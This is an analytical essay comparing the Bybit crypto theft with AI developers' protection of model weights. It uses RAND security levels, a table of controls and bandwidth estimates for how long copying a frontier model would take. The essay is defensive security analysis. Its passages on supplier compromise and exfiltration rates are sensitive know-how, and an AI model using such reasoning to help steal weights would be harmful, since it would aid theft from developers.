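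RAND's experts gave crime syndicates a better than 80% chance of tricking staff at an average technology company, or of widening access they already have there. The thieves took 17 days from entering Safe to robbing Bybit, less than the several months RAND allows a syndicate. A capable criminal group could perhaps have carried out the same theft, though outsiders know only about the steps that left traces.

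If so, Bybit's defences were weaker than losing to a state would suggest. But the theft also doesn't show whether a firm that stops criminals would stop a state making a serious effort. The evidence on that comes from RAND's experts and the record of espionage.

Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* cites an international sanctions-monitoring team that documented that North Korea stole $2.8 billion from crypto companies between January 2024 and September 2025, in more than 40 thefts. That is about two thefts a month, and the Bybit theft accounts for over half the money.

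North Korea's interest in model weights is less certain. Recorded Future notes that breaking into exchanges is labour-intensive at every phase, from reconnaissance to running fake developer personas, so a better model would be useful to the thieves. But they could get much of that benefit from a stolen login, without finding the chips to run a terabyte-sized model. States with more chips and an AI industry have a stronger reason to steal weights. The argument is therefore stronger if "such a group" means any state-backed team of similar skill.

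### Bybit on RAND's scale

We can compare Bybit with AI developers on RAND's scale. The 2026 estimate puts leading developers at about SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. RAND wrote its lists of security measures for model weights, so we read "weights" as "keys" when applying them to Bybit. Much of what RAND lists, such as security team size and staff screening, is not public for Bybit, but the investigations revealed enough to check several of the most important measures.

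Bybit's key storage was better than SL3 requires. Its hardware wallets signed transactions without releasing their keys, and RAND wants weights at SL5 to be held in a locked device that works on the same principle. A pocket-sized wallet would not meet RAND's standard for resisting physical attack, but no AI developer is known to have anything equivalent for a frontier model.

The rest of the system fell short of RAND's lists in several places:

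- **Simple access (SL3).** RAND wants any code that reaches the secret to provide only simple forms of access. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Bybit's wallet contract could run arbitrary code from other contracts, and Rivas and colleagues conclude that it had a much larger attack surface than Bybit needed.
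- **Comparison with an approved copy (SL3).** RAND wants frequent comparisons between the software in use and a protected master copy. The altered signing page was live for almost 47 hours.
- **Security review (SL3).** RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. No public account of the theft mentions such a review at Bybit.
- **A 24-hour wait for code changes (SL4).** The false transaction replaced the wallet's program immediately.

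Bybit could have automated part of the security review. Rivas and colleagues note that anyone can use Safe's programming interface to monitor signatures sent to its server. A program at Bybit could have checked the first signature against the draft transaction, found that they didn't match, and warned the other signers.

SL3 also requires two independent layers, each of which must hold even if the other fails completely. Bybit passes this test for copying keys, because a thief who extracted the key from one device would still have needed two more. It fails for false transactions, where the second layer was each signer's check of the device's screen. That check failed for all three signers because they relied on the web page. Once the thieves controlled the page, the other safeguards no longer protected the money.

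RAND's rule on suppliers is harder to apply. At SL3, a company must confirm that any supplier that might have access to sensitive materials is as secure as the company itself. Safe, where one developer's login was enough to change the live website, was clearly not secure enough for a customer with $1.5 billion in one wallet. But Safe never had access to Bybit's keys, so on a literal reading the rule might not have covered it. On the same reading, Bybit would meet another SL3 rule, that no outside service has access to the secret.

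SL2 is therefore a reasonable rating for Bybit in February 2025, though it had some measures from higher levels. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another, so Bybit's excellent key storage doesn't raise its rating. The rating is uncertain because much about Bybit's internal security is unknown, and even SL2 assumes that it had the basics in place.

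### Where the scale does not fit keys

Because RAND's lists are about copying a secret, a custodian could follow them literally and still approve a transaction like Bybit's.

Some of RAND's measures would also have to change for a custodian. Limits on outgoing data would become limits on outgoing money. At SL5, RAND calls for having no way to recover a lost decryption key. An AI developer that loses a key can still use another copy of its weights, but a custodian that followed the same rule for its signing keys could permanently lose its clients' money.

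A version of the scale for custodians would need a separate list of authorisation measures, such as independent decoding of transactions and delays on changes to a wallet's rules.

### What the grades say about AI developers

If the estimates are right, leading AI developers are about one level above where Bybit was, so it is false that they are "no better protected". It may still be true of other developers, since Thiergart thought in 2025 that some were well below the leaders.

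However, the claim can also mean that AI developers, like Bybit, would fail to stop a state-backed group. The evidence for this reading is better, because no outside estimate puts the industry at SL4 and Anthropic described its 2025 protections as aimed at non-state attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports no sign that the US government will force companies to do more, so progress depends mostly on the companies.

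### The controls side by side

No security researcher appears to have published a direct comparison of crypto custodians and AI developers. RAND comes closest, comparing its proposed device for model weights to the protection of the master keys behind website certificates.

The table below uses Coinbase as the regulated custodian and Anthropic as the AI developer, because each has published more than most of its peers. "Checked" means investigators, auditors, examiners or the public blockchain provide evidence from outside the firm. "Self-reported" means the firm is the only source.

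| Control | Regulated custodian (Coinbase) | Bybit, February 2025 | AI developer now (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret kept offline | Self-reported: 98% of bitcoin, in 2024 | Checked: keys stayed in signing devices | Self-reported: not for copies in use; some isolated systems planned |
| Hardware or cryptography that prevents copying | Self-reported: key shares never come together | Checked: hardware wallets | Unknown: a published design, but no report that Claude runs on it |
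| Approval by several people | Unknown: number of staff approvers unpublished | Checked: three signatures | Self-reported: a second person approves access |
| Independent check of what people approve | Self-reported: writes its own staking transactions | Checked: none that worked | Self-reported: written reasons and extra code reviews |
| Limits and delays | Self-reported: 48-hour wait for Vault withdrawals | Checked: no delay on replacing the wallet's program | Self-reported: network limit of unpublished size |
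| Suppliers | Unknown for signing software | Checked: one Safe login could change the live page | Self-reported: hosting partners must have approval controls |
| Staff devices | Unknown | Checked: no sign of a break-in at Bybit | Self-reported: only approved programs may run |
| Insiders | Self-reported: fired bribed support staff, but took months to connect the cases | Unknown | Self-reported: no claim to stop "sophisticated insiders" |
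| Outside examination | Checked: New York examiners, findings mostly private | Checked: ISO 27001, which covers management | Checked: SOC 2 and ISO 27001, mainly for customers' data |

Eight of Bybit's nine cells are checked, compared with one each for Coinbase and Anthropic, mostly because investigators examined Bybit after the theft. On 20 February 2025, the day before the theft, an outsider would have seen a firm with a cold wallet, several signers, a security certificate and a clean record. Anthropic's column is more detailed than that, but readers still have to take most of it on trust.

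Regulatory supervision probably added little to Bybit's security. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that French regulators confirmed only a week before the theft that Bybit was off their blacklist.

Custodians do better in several rows of the table because they can keep a tiny secret offline and sometimes face state examiners. AI developers do better in others because their files take time to move, although those files are online, exist in multiple copies and are accessible to more people.

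### The case that Bybit was ahead

For almost two days, the thieves controlled the page Bybit's signers used, but they never obtained a key. No AI developer has had a comparable public test of how well its weights resist copying. Weights would be easier to reach than Bybit's keys were, because programs have standing permission to read them, whereas no program could sign for Bybit's cold wallet without its signers. Ethereum also checked that Bybit's transactions had enough signatures, while Anthropic enforces its two-person rule through its own systems.

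Bybit's secret would therefore probably have been harder to copy than an AI developer's. But that didn't matter once the thieves could get valid signatures without a copy, and Bybit had little to stop them from doing so.

### The case that AI developers are ahead

AI developers look better protected than Bybit was if each firm is judged by how well it prevents the loss it fears most. Bybit could lose a whole wallet by approving one fraudulent transaction, and it had no further safeguard after the third signature. An attacker who deceives an Anthropic employee into approving access still has to find the weights and get a very large file out without being noticed.

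Anthropic also reports having controls at the points where Safe and Bybit failed. It requires extra reviews for some code changes, grants only temporary access to model weights and allows only approved programs to run.

Some security specialists criticize the crypto industry's security. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits blamed the industry's resistance to traditional corporate security controls, among other things. In Blockworks' *Crypto custodians should learn from TradFi*, a writer with two decades in cybersecurity argues that custodians may need to spend ten times as much on security to match major financial institutions.

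The factor of ten is a comparison with banks, based partly on the writer's own observations. It is evidence against assuming that custodians' security is mature, but it doesn't show that AI developers' security is more mature. Anthropic's lapses in 2026, when unpublished files and source code became public, suggest that its everyday security was also uneven.

### Which rows decide it

Whether Bybit was better or worse protected than AI developers are now depends mostly on limits and suppliers. The rows on offline storage, hardware and shared approval can't settle the question, because Bybit had all three and still lost the money. The row on outside examination affects how much to trust the other cells.

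An AI developer's main advantage over Bybit is the time it takes to copy the weights, which depends on how fast data can leave. A thief with the same 17 days that the Bybit thieves had inside Safe's systems would need about 11 megabits per second to copy a 2-terabyte model, or about 1.1 megabits per second to copy only the useful part if that were 200 gigabytes. A total limit well below 1 megabit per second would prevent either theft in that time, while a limit of 20 megabits per second would allow both.

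Anthropic has not published its limit on outgoing data. A low limit would be hard to apply to a public service, because 1.1 megabits per second is enough to send plain text to only about 1,700 people at 20 tokens per second each. If the developer can tell customers' answers from stolen weights, it has a second layer of protection that Bybit lacked. Otherwise, its secret is more exposed than Bybit's was, and it has little extra time to notice a theft.

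The limit on outgoing data must also cover every copy of the weights. An attacker might take them from a hosting partner with looser limits, much as the Bybit thieves went through Safe. Anthropic says its partners must have approval controls, but outsiders can't tell whether partners' limits on outgoing data match its own. Outsiders similarly can't tell who writes the software that a regulated custodian's staff use to approve transactions.

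Bybit protected its secret against copying better than AI developers protect theirs, but leading developers are probably better protected against their worst outcome than Bybit was against its worst outcome. The second judgement relies on what the developers say about themselves.

### Whether the conclusion follows

A state-backed group could plausibly steal model weights, but the Bybit theft is only modest evidence of that. It shows that a capable group will look for a weak supplier and that several approvals can fail together, and both points apply to AI developers. It doesn't show that such a group could get terabytes out of a monitored network. The outside estimates, which place the industry below SL4, are better evidence.

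In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer" for people who think AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable, since attackers have many possible ways in and need to succeed only once. He notes that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

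Brundage nevertheless thinks that protection is sometimes worth the effort, especially for weights. The cost of Stuxnet supports his view. Billion-dollar operations are the largest category RAND defines, and even the leading states can run only a handful of them a year. The Bybit theft required a far smaller operation. If stealing weights required a billion-dollar one, far fewer attackers could do it.

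### The reply that nobody has stolen frontier weights

In AI developers' favor, no closed frontier model's weights are known to have been stolen, while thieves have robbed many crypto firms. This is some evidence that people who want money or attention haven't stolen any weights. Banerjee explains in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief who sold access to a stolen model would be easy to identify. The original developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response.

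This test works only if the thief lets other people use the model. Banerjee is more worried about theft by states, and a state could keep the copy for its own use.

The comparison is also lopsided because North Korean thieves have had a reason to concentrate on cryptocurrency, which they can spend. Bybit could have given the same reply in 2023, when it advertised that it had never been hacked, and the reply would have been true until the day of the theft.
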